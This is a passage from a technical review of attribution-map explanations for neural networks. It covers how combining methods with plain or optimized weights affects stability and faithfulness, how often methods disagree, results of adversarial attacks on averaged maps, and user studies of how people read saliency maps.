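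The formula uses the correlation between changes in the maps, not between the maps themselves. Two methods can highlight entirely different pixels and still become unstable at the same inputs, for example near a sharp bend in the function the network computes. Averaging maps that disagree therefore does not necessarily make the result more stable.

### Weights chosen for each prediction

Decker and colleagues replace the plain mean with a weighted one, $\phi^\omega = \sum_i \omega_i\phi^i$, and calculate new weights for every prediction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The calculation works for any quality measure of the form

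$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|A\phi - b\|^2,$$

where lower is better. For infidelity, $A$ adds up the scores of the features removed in a random trial, and $b$ is the actual drop in the model's output. For average sensitivity with squared distances, $A$ leaves the map as it is, and $b$ is the map of a slightly perturbed input.

Let $e_i = A\phi^i - b$ be the error of method $i$ in one trial. Because the weights add up to 1, the error of the weighted average is $\sum_i \omega_i e_i$, and the best weights solve

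$$\min_\omega\; \omega^\top M\,\omega \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i\omega_i = 1, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[e_i^\top e_j\big].$$

The diagonal of $M$ contains each method's own score on the quality measure, and the other entries measure how closely the errors of each pair of methods align. The optimization problem is a standard quadratic program, which software can solve reliably because a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

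A generalization of Rieger and Hansen's identity gives the gain from combining:

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i\omega_i\,Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\sum_i\omega_i\,\|A(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\|^2.$$

With equal weights, $b$ equal to the true explanation and an $A$ that leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the original result. As printed, it doesn't work for average sensitivity. It uses the same $b$ for all methods, but each method has its own map of the perturbed input. The formula should again use the spread of the changes in the methods' maps. For the gradient and the Shapley values in the example, the printed formula would give a squared change of 0.88 for the plain average instead of 0.51. The quadratic program still works if each $e_i$ uses that method's own map of the perturbed input.

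Optimal weights can't do worse than the best single method on the measure being optimized, because the permitted choices include giving that method a weight of 1 and all the others 0. In the example, a weight of $w$ on the gradient gives a squared change of $2(0.01 + 0.99w)^2$. This is smallest at $w = 0$, so the optimal combination for stability is the Shapley values alone.

This guarantee doesn't extend to other measures. For changes much smaller than 0.01, the gradient predicts the output exactly, while the Shapley values predict only about half the effect of a change in $x_1$. Optimizing infidelity for such small changes would therefore put all the weight on the gradient, the opposite of the choice for stability. In experiments by Decker and colleagues, the weights optimized for faithfulness made explanations less stable than the plain mean did on four of five networks.

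Optimizing for stability alone could give all the weight to a method that returned the same map for every image. By default, Decker and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of infidelity and average sensitivity, which is still a quadratic program. But the two measures have different units, so weighting them equally doesn't make them equally important. For the single methods they tested, infidelity was around 3 on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on MobileNetV2, while average sensitivity was mostly between 0.5 and 1 on both. The sum therefore probably favours faithfulness much more strongly on ResNet-18.

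In practice, a program has to estimate the weights from a limited number $m$ of random trials, and weights that fit those trials may do less well on new ones. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_\omega Q(\phi^\omega) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\hat\omega$ are the estimated weights. Four times as many trials halve the bound. But the constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that a single method can make in a trial. With seven methods, a probability of 95% and the 50 trials that Decker and colleagues used, the bound allows a shortfall of almost four times that largest error. No weighted average can do that badly anyway, so the bound excludes nothing. It would take more than 770 trials to exclude anything, and far more for sensitivity, where $C$ also grows with the square root of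 the number of pixels. The theorem shows that the estimated weights eventually become nearly optimal, but whether 50 trials are enough is a matter for experiments.

### How much the methods disagree

The argument for a plain mean assumes that the methods are imperfect estimates of the same explanation. If so, their maps should usually be similar. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied how similar the maps are and what users do when they differ.

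The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they had different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy supported the decision in one explanation and opposed it in another. But 24 of the 25 said that scores from different methods were not comparable, which is a problem for an approach that averages them.

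Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. One is the top-k overlap between two explanations, and three are stricter versions that count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

One study compared LIME, a SHAP method, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on court records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the court records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, less than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations for most pairs.

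The results for photographs varied with the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The methods differed as well as the features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature size.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose the explanation from the method they considered better in general, or the one that matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do about disagreements in their own work, but this figure covers only the 14 participants who said they encountered them. Of those 14, seven had personal rules of thumb,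 five described no solution and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

More recent work still finds substantial disagreement. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-risk system that averages SHAP and LIME scores. Over a sample of applicants, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature was eleventh in the SHAP ranking. The Kendall correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs, was 0.43 for the eight shared features. With so few features, that is not significantly different from zero. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging such rankings produces a ranking that is "not the consensus of anything". They suggest combining the sets of top features instead, for example by keeping only those that both methods select.

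*GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. It attributes disagreement to differences in how the methods remove features and handle feature interactions. On this view, the methods measure different things, so averaging them can't be expected to remove the disagreement as it would noise.

### Answers to different questions

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make this precise for eight methods. They show that each one fits a linear model to the network, but on a different set of inputs around $x$:

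| Method | Inputs on which the linear model should match the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs extremely close to $x$ |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | $x$ with normally distributed noise |
| Gradient times input | $x$ multiplied by a number just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | $x$ multiplied by any number from 0 to 1 |
| LIME, SHAP, occlusion | $x$ with some features set to zero |

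The methods also differ in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes. Those in the last row give different weights to the possible sets of features. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the scheme, although Rieger and Hansen included them in their averages.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\ell(f, g, x)$ be the error of a simple model $g$ at input $x$, and let

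$$d = \min_g\max_x\,\ell(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the chosen kind can achieve. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of $x$, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d$. The proof is short. Every explanation has some input where its error is greatest, and by definition that error is at least $d$. The line from $x$ to that input is a neighbourhood in which the explanation fails.

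The theorem's proof applies to every explanation of the chosen kind, however it was produced. An average of linear models is itself a linear model, so the theorem applies to the average too. Yet Decker and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to combine methods, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* presents it as a limit on any single method.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both features between 0 and 1, the linear model $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + 0.25$ achieves the smallest possible worst-case error, 0.25. The model that follows the gradient at $(1.00, 0.99)$ is $x_1$, which is exact near that input but off by 1 at $(0, 1)$. The combined model is off by almost 0.25 at $(1.00, 0.99)$. A combination can therefore reduce the worst error over all inputs while making the explanation less accurate near the input being explained.

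Han and colleagues recommend deciding which neighbourhood matters and choosing a method to match. In one experiment, they took a network that predicts life expectancy and changed the features that each method ranked lowest, to see which method best identified unimportant features. SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added to the features, and the other methods did best when the features were replaced with zero.

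Averaging can fail even when every method is right. For the linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(4, 1)$, the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so a small change in $x_2$ has twice the effect of the same change in $x_1$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley values, all with a baseline of zero, give $(4, 2)$, because $x_1$ contributes twice as much to the output as $x_2$. Scaled to add up to 1, the two maps are $(1/3, 2/3)$ and $(2/3, 1/3)$, and their average is $(1/2, 1/2)$. This implies that the features are equally important, which is wrong both for the effect of small changes and for the contribution to the output. Without the scaling, the average would be $(2.5, 2)$, which ranks $x_1$ first, so the ranking also depends on the scaling.

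The same division appears in the disagreement study. On the court records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods are based on the same choices, such as how to define an absent feature and which baseline to use. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model", and asking which method is correct usually makes no sense.

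Optimized weights are less open to this objection than a plain mean, because the quality measure defines what the combined map should estimate. If a user wants to know the effect of blurring random patches, the weights that minimize infidelity for such patches give the best estimate that a weighted combination of the available maps can provide. The individual methods needn't estimate the same thing. With unlimited trials, minimizing infidelity over all possible maps would do at least as well. But 50 trials can't determine 150,000 separate scores, though they may be enough to determine seven weights.

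*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) considers a similar objection to combining explanations written by language models. Its impossibility theorem also applies to a combined explanation, since that is still a single explanation. The paper replies that a consensus of independent, nearly optimal explanations is wrong on fewer inputs. This argument doesn't easily apply to attribution methods that all use the gradient of the same network, because they are hardly independent.

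The assumption that averaged maps share a target is much safer when the maps come from one method. Repeated runs of LIME on the same image estimate the same quantity and differ only by independent random error, so averaging 10 runs cuts the variance to a tenth. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies averages of one method's scores over independently trained models. These scores also have a common mean. The paper proves that averaging them with equal weights ranks features that aren't interchangeable at least as stably as any method that uses the same number of models and treats interchangeable features as ties. But that average describes what such models typically rely on, so it may not explain the prediction of the particular model in use.

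## Combining methods: what the experiments found

An average can be less stable than its most stable member, so the most useful experiments compare an aggregate with the best single method, not just a typical one. Rieger and Hansen appear to be the only ones to have attacked an aggregate directly. Most other tests use random noise.

### Attacks on an average of three maps

Rieger and Hansen attacked their plain average, but not the variant that penalizes disagreement, on the network VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The average combined the gradient map, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They left out integrated gradients because it took about 30 times as long to compute, and attacked it only on its own. They used an attack from Dombrowski and colleagues that alters a photograph until its map resembles that of another photograph.

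Rieger and Hansen also tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know which method the defender uses. They designed images to change the Guided Backpropagation map, then computed layer-wise relevance propagation maps for the same images. For most photographs, the layer-wise relevance propagation maps moved much less towards the attack's target. The paper shows these results only as scatter plots, without averages, but they are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer between methods only to a limited extent. This limited transfer is also why averaging maps from different methods might help, since a perturbation that changes one map may leave the others partly intact.

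In the harder setting, the attacker knows which methods the average contains and attacks the average itself. Two maps from the same method resemble each other somewhat even before the attack, so the table shows how much the attack increased similarity to the target. An increase of zero would mean the attack failed completely.

| Map under attack | Increase in correlation with target | Increase in overlap of top 10% | Mean squared change to the image |
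|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average resisted the attack better than any single map, although the attacker still moved it a good part of the way toward the target. It did hardly better than the gradient map when measured by squared distance to the target, but Rieger and Hansen trusted that measure less because it didn't match the changes they could see.

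The last column shows that the attack on the average changed the pixel values only about two thirds as much as the attack on the gradient map, and about a third as much as the attack on Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as another sign of robustness. But it could also mean that the search stopped too early, and that an attack that changed the image as much as the others did would have been more successful. Rieger and Hansen ran 1,500 steps against the average and don't report whether more steps would have helped.

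The goal of a second attack was to empty a central square of the map, covering a quarter of the image. The square's share of the averaged map's total score fell from 37% to 5%. The averaged map therefore kept about 14% of the square's original share, compared with 1% to 6% for the single methods, but its centre would still have looked almost blank to a viewer.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* cites Rieger and Hansen's work as an example of how combining explanations can defend against attacks. They tested three methods on one network with 100 photographs. They suggest that averaging different methods smooths the map much as SmoothGrad does, with less computation, but their results include no attack on SmoothGrad. They also left out Grad-CAM, because they chose methods that earlier attacks had fooled. They assume that the attacker can't change the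 network. Averaging would offer little protection against an attack like one they cite, which altered the network's weights and changed the maps of all the methods considered.

### Random noise and optimized weights

Decker and colleagues tested plain and optimized aggregates on 500 ImageNet images and five models, adding random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each input value. The aggregates combined seven gradient-based methods, including VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. The researchers had to leave Guided Backpropagation out of the MLP-Mixer aggregates because it was designed for networks with ReLUs. The table gives average sensitivity, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

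| Model | Gradient map | Best single method | Plain mean | Weights optimized for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.994 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.800 | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.964 | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.022 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1.200 | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

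The plain mean was more sensitive than the best single method on four of the five models. On VGG16, its sensitivity was 26% below the average of the seven methods. The formula in the previous section gives roughly the same reduction for seven equally stable methods whose changes have a correlation of 0.5. The variant that penalizes disagreement lowered sensitivity by another 1% to 5%.

The optimized weights beat each individual method on all five models, by 15% to 32%. Decker and colleagues chose the weights with 50 random trials and measured the result on 200 new ones. Fifty trials were therefore enough in practice, although their theorem guarantees nothing with so few.

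The advantage also held under the measures that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, which use relative changes. Relative measures matter here because Decker and colleagues scale each map so that its highest score is 1. A map with a few isolated peaks then has low scores almost everywhere, and can have a low sensitivity for that reason alone. On ResNet18, the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input was 3.27 for the optimized weights, 3.61 for Guided Backpropagation and 5.33 for the plain mean.

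A more serious problem with the measurements is that the sensitivity formula keeps the weights fixed while the input changes, but the method calculates new weights for every prediction. Suppose one method always gives the scores $(1, 0)$ and another always gives $(0, 1)$, so both are perfectly stable. If the first method's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between two nearly identical images, the aggregate goes from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$ and the top feature changes. Decker and colleagues found that the weights differed greatly between images. They don't report how much the weights differ between an image and its noisy copy, so a user who recalculates the weights for the copy might see larger changes than those in the table.

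Nobody appears to have attacked an aggregate whose weights were optimized. Decker and colleagues estimated maximum sensitivity from random perturbations, without searching for the perturbation that changes the explanation most.

### The share of Guided Backpropagation

Choosing weights for stability could give more weight to Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are stable partly because they copy the image. Decker and colleagues show the weights only as box plots, and only for the version that optimizes stability and faithfulness together, so they give no average weight for Guided Backpropagation. For most methods, the weights ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, and which methods got more weight depended on the model.

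Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of its influence. They added methods one at a time on ResNet18, with 100 images, and optimized the weights for stability at each step:

| Methods combined | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and VarGrad | 0.52 |
| plus Guided Backpropagation | 0.43 |
| plus SmoothGrad | 0.42 |
| plus integrated gradients | 0.41 |
| plus gradient times input | 0.41 |
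| plus the gradient map | 0.41 |

The gain levelled off at about five methods, and most of it came when Guided Backpropagation was added. The order in which the methods were added somewhat exaggerates its contribution, since a third method usually adds more than a sixth.

*CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It describes a network trained to merge several maps into one mask. Guided Backpropagation contributed most to the mask's quality, though removing any one method lowered that quality only slightly. Guided Backpropagation's maps trace edges, which probably helps the network draw a mask whether or not the maps explain the prediction.

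The MLP-Mixer result shows that optimized weights can also help without Guided Backpropagation. Decker and colleagues also left that method out of their tests on four further datasets, all with ResNet18. The plain mean beat VarGrad, the best single method, on three of them (CIFAR-10, blood cells and tissue samples). On skin lesions, the plain mean had a sensitivity of 0.475, worse than VarGrad's 0.390, and combining the six methods with optimized weights gave 0.389, practically the same as VarGrad alone.

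None of these experiments randomized the network's weights to check whether the combined explanation still depends on what the network learned. Decker and colleagues describe how to add such a check to their optimization but don't try it. Their formula subtracts a term for how much the explanation changes when the network is randomized, so the optimization would no longer be guaranteed to find the best weights for combining the methods.

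### Stability at the expense of faithfulness

Decker and colleagues measured faithfulness with a different set of seven methods, including Grad-CAM but not Guided Backpropagation. They blurred random regions covering 20% of an image and correlated each region's attribution scores with the drop in the model's output. The table gives this correlation for a convolutional network and two transformers. Higher values are better.

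| Explanation | DenseNet121 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.388 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.311 | 0.227 |
| Plain mean | 0.370 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Weights for stability | 0.339 | 0.288 | 0.224 |
| Weights for both | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.265 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.275 |

On DenseNet121, the weights chosen for stability made the explanation less faithful than SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM alone. The weights chosen to balance stability and faithfulness also scored slightly below those two methods. The weights chosen for faithfulness did best on every model, but their gain over the best single method was about 5% on DenseNet121, compared with about 20% on the transformers.

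The plain mean did badly on DeiT because several of the methods it averaged did badly. EigenCAM had a correlation of only 0.058 and three others had about 0.12, yet each had the same weight as Grad-CAM. Optimizing the weights can exclude such methods.

The trade-off also depends on which methods are available to combine. When Decker and colleagues tested ResNet18 with the earlier set that included Guided Backpropagation, they removed the highest-scored pixels and measured how much the model's confidence fell. The weights chosen for stability gave the best results on this test.

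In their 2019 tests, Rieger and Hansen got better results for the plain mean. They removed segments of ImageNet photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. On five networks, the average of five methods matched or beat the best single method. The margin ranged from zero on ResNet50, where the average and Guided Backpropagation both scored 80.9, to 3.3 points on ResNet101. On MNIST, the average performed about as well as the best single methods. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explanations are less uncertain for such simple tasks, so averaging has less error to remove.

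Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with the areas that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. The average of all five methods had a similarity to these areas of 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the network. Averaging only the two best methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, gave 0.65 to 0.70. Adding the weaker methods therefore made the average worse, although Rieger and Hansen picked the two after seeing how each method scored on the same photographs.

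### Scores, ranks and products

Even when two maps have the same total, the one with sharper peaks largely determines which pixels rank highest in their average. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) therefore transforms every map so that its scores follow the same normal distribution before averaging. It incorrectly describes Rieger and Hansen as averaging maps without scaling them. They do scale the maps, but only to equalize the totals. *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) provides a software library with several ways of scaling and combining maps.

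*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines ranks instead of scores. This avoids having to put scores on a common scale, but it discards the size of the differences between features.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) multiplies maps from several layers of one network, all made with the same method. A region keeps a high score only if its score is high in every layer's map. Multiplication did better than the geometric mean on the paper's main quality measure. Since the geometric mean is a root of the product, both rank the pixels identically and would have the same top-k overlap and rank correlation. The advantage must therefore come from how strongly the product fades the lower scores. Multiplication could be easier to attack than an average, because an attacker who reduces a region's score to zero in one layer removes that region from the combined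 map.

One procedure from Bhatt and colleagues learns a combined explanation that is less complex than the individual ones, and so easier to read. Their other procedure combines the Shapley values of an input with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data to reduce sensitivity. This is closer to smoothing than to combining methods, because all the values come from the same method. The resulting explanation describes the neighbours as well as the input, which may matter to someone who wants to know why a model rejected their own application.

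### Unstable explanations as a warning

A developer can warn users about unstable explanations instead of trying to make every explanation stable. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on eight tabular datasets in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024). They combined DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation in two ways, with a plain mean and with a weighted average of the features' ranks. The weighted average moves a feature down the list when the methods give it scores with different signs. If the scores are $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, for example, the plain mean is zero, although all three methods mark the feature as relevant.

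One test of an explanation generates about 100 similar records by moving the original record slightly towards typical records in the data, and drops those that get a different label. Robustness is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the explanations of the remaining records. The test flags an explanation as not robust if this average is below 0.8, and as uncertain if it is above 0.8 but the explanations of nearby records tend to be unstable.

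They had no correct answers to check the flags against, so they trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset. They reasoned that where explanations are unstable, the networks should disagree about the label more often. The last two columns of the table show how well robustness separates the records the networks agree on from those they disagree on. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

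| Dataset | Flagged, ranks | Flagged, mean | Separation, ranks | Separation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 25% | 7% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Cancer | 38% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| White wine | 93% | 44% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Adult income | 37% | 27% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Bank marketing | 35% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Home-equity credit | 37% | 39% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ocean | 21% | 47% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On the eighth dataset, mushrooms, both versions flagged every explanation, although all three networks classified every record correctly. Vascotto and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold for each dataset, which would reduce such extremes. But the two aggregates flagged very different shares of the same records, so whether an explanation is flagged depends partly on how the developer combines the methods.

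The validation is weak. Separation was close to chance or below it in several cases. Where it was better, the flags may just have picked out records near the border between two classes, where predictions are uncertain anyway. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model's uncertainty directly, rejecting explanations when the model has had too little relevant training data. Comparing the two kinds of warning on the same records would show whether the extra explanations add anything.

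An aggregate can be more robust than its most robust member. On MobileNetV2, Decker and colleagues' plain mean was more stable than all seven of its members. Vascotto and colleagues state that this can't happen, and in their experiments the aggregate's robustness lay between those of its members. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines explanations from different models, treats their limit as established.

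### Agreement between methods

A simpler warning sign would be disagreement between methods on a single unperturbed input. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness. In its case study on German credit data, two SHAP methods and LIME showed similar patterns for features such as loan duration and amount. Where methods disagree, the paper recommends that analysts look more closely before acting on a prediction.

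But methods can agree and still be unstable. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, the gradient map and integrated gradients with a zero baseline agree perfectly at each input, yet both flip completely from one input to the other. For the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradient is constant and the Shapley values change only gradually, so both methods are stable, but they can rank the features in opposite orders.

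Pratama and Tseng expected SHAP and LIME to agree on the top features of their credit-risk model and inferred that combining them would be more robust. But agreement between the two methods doesn't test robustness. Testing it would require explaining slightly changed applications.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output score and use the same units, such as pixels or segments, then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features. Next, the analyst estimates each method's sampling error by comparing its result with that of a much longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

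### Transformers, language models and other recent tests

The few recent experiments on combining methods add little evidence on robustness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, tested an equal mix of SHAP and LIME on census records used to predict income. LIME alone scored better than the mix. The mix did score better than the mean of the two methods' scores, which they take as evidence that combining has a stabilizing effect. However, the score measures the gap in stability between demographic groups, so a method that was equally unstable for everyone would get a perfect score.

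For transformers, Decker and colleagues report the faithfulness of aggregates but not their sensitivity, and no one appears to have attacked an aggregate for a transformer. Choosing which methods to combine may also be harder for transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 individual methods on transformers and convolutional networks and notes that modern transformer designs break the assumptions behind several families of methods. A plain mean would give a method that does not work on transformers as much weight as the others.

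The closest work on text is *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which explains classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the words. It aims to guarantee that if an attacker changes a few words to alter the prediction, those words will be among the highest-scored. The method combines predictions rather than attribution methods, and it concerns attacks that change the label. No study appears to have tested combined attribution methods on language models that generate text.

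### Computing time

A plain mean of several attribution methods takes as long to compute as all of those methods together. Averaging the gradient map, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation takes roughly three forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for softplus smoothing and 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

Finding optimized weights takes much longer. Decker and colleagues timed the search for weights to combine seven methods on one graphics card. Optimizing for faithfulness took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image. Optimizing for stability took from 8 seconds per image on ResNet18 to 37 on DenseNet121, because the program must compute every method's map for each of the 50 noisy copies, or 350 maps. Decker and colleagues consider the extra time minor for critical decisions. The wait is reasonable for a single medical scan, but explaining 10,000 images with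 DenseNet121 would take more than four days.

Vascotto and colleagues' warning system computes about 300 explanations for each prediction, plus explanations for the validation data. This is manageable for their small tabular networks but would be slow for large image models.

No published experiment appears to compare a smoothed single method with an aggregate of several methods under attack when both use the same computing time. So we can't tell whether a developer who has time for 50 passes through the model should use them to run several methods or to smooth one.

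## User studies: how non-experts read attribution maps

An attribution map that barely changes under noise or attack helps only people who can read it correctly. Robustness and faithfulness measures don't test this, because they compare maps with other maps or with the model's output. To find out what people learn from maps, researchers run experiments, mostly with participants who have no training in machine learning. Participants usually do one of the following:

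- predict what a model will output for new inputs, after studying examples with or without maps;
- judge whether one of the model's predictions is right;
- make a decision of their own, such as guessing someone's age from a photograph, with the model's prediction and a map as advice;
- rate how clear a map is or how much they trust the model.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's self-reported ratings with how accurately they predicted a simulated AI's decisions. The 200 participants made their predictions from charts with highlighted regions. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group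 with fully correct highlighting, but most of the correlations in the other groups were close to zero.

Earlier studies had similar results. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of an explanation method. The average rating fell from 3.8 out of 5 after the task to 3.5 once participants saw how well they had done. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which tested explanations of systems that learn by trial and error, also found that self-ratings didn't track accuracy.

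Improved ratings are therefore hard to interpret. The students surveyed by Bhusal and colleagues preferred the maps of retrained networks, and in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model raised perceived understanding and trust. Neither result shows that anyone understood the model better. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people ranked maps that seven methods produced for the same artwork. Such rankings measure how well a map matches the viewer's idea of what matters in the picture, not how well it shows what influenced the model's output.

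*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, doesn't settle the question either. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

Ratings show what people prefer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, participants would give up a model with explanations for one without them only if the second was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

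### Predicting a model's decisions

Baer and colleagues wanted to know how accurate a map has to be to help people. Each chart showed a jagged line of 200 points. One stretch of 30 points contained an added peak or valley, and this alone determined the AI's decision. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to find the right stretch.

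Baer and colleagues showed one group highlighting in the right place. For the other three groups, they shifted the highlighting sideways so that it only partly overlapped the decisive stretch of the chart. Everyone practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more without feedback. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
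|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference in average accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but accuracy at 70% and 55% was clearly worse than with a perfect map. Even with perfect highlighting, individual results varied widely. 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others did hardly better than guessing. At 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right.

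In the chart experiment, a shift of 9 points, less than 5% of the chart's width, left 70% overlap but removed most of the benefit. This seems to count against the argument by Kamath and colleagues that overlap scores exaggerate the importance of small shifts. Shifts probably matter less on a photograph, where a viewer can recognize the object next to the highlighted area.

The experiment used artificial maps and a simulated AI that followed a simple rule. It also had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the badly shifted maps distracted people or merely failed to help.

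Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a real network and compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. Their 64 participants had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. They predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, after seeing 12 similar examples for each with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

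Participants who saw attribution maps correctly predicted whether the network would succeed 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't see maps. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The main problem, which the maps didn't solve, was that participants expected the network to succeed too often, predicting success in 67% of cases when it succeeded in 43%. Even with maps, they correctly predicted fewer than half of the network's errors.

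Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, show how much the benefit of attribution maps depends on the task. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments, with about 30 people per condition after exclusions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They saw maps only while studying, so they had to learn something that applied to new images.

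In one experiment, the network told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The last used two kinds of fox that the network often confused. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests:

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
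| Map unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

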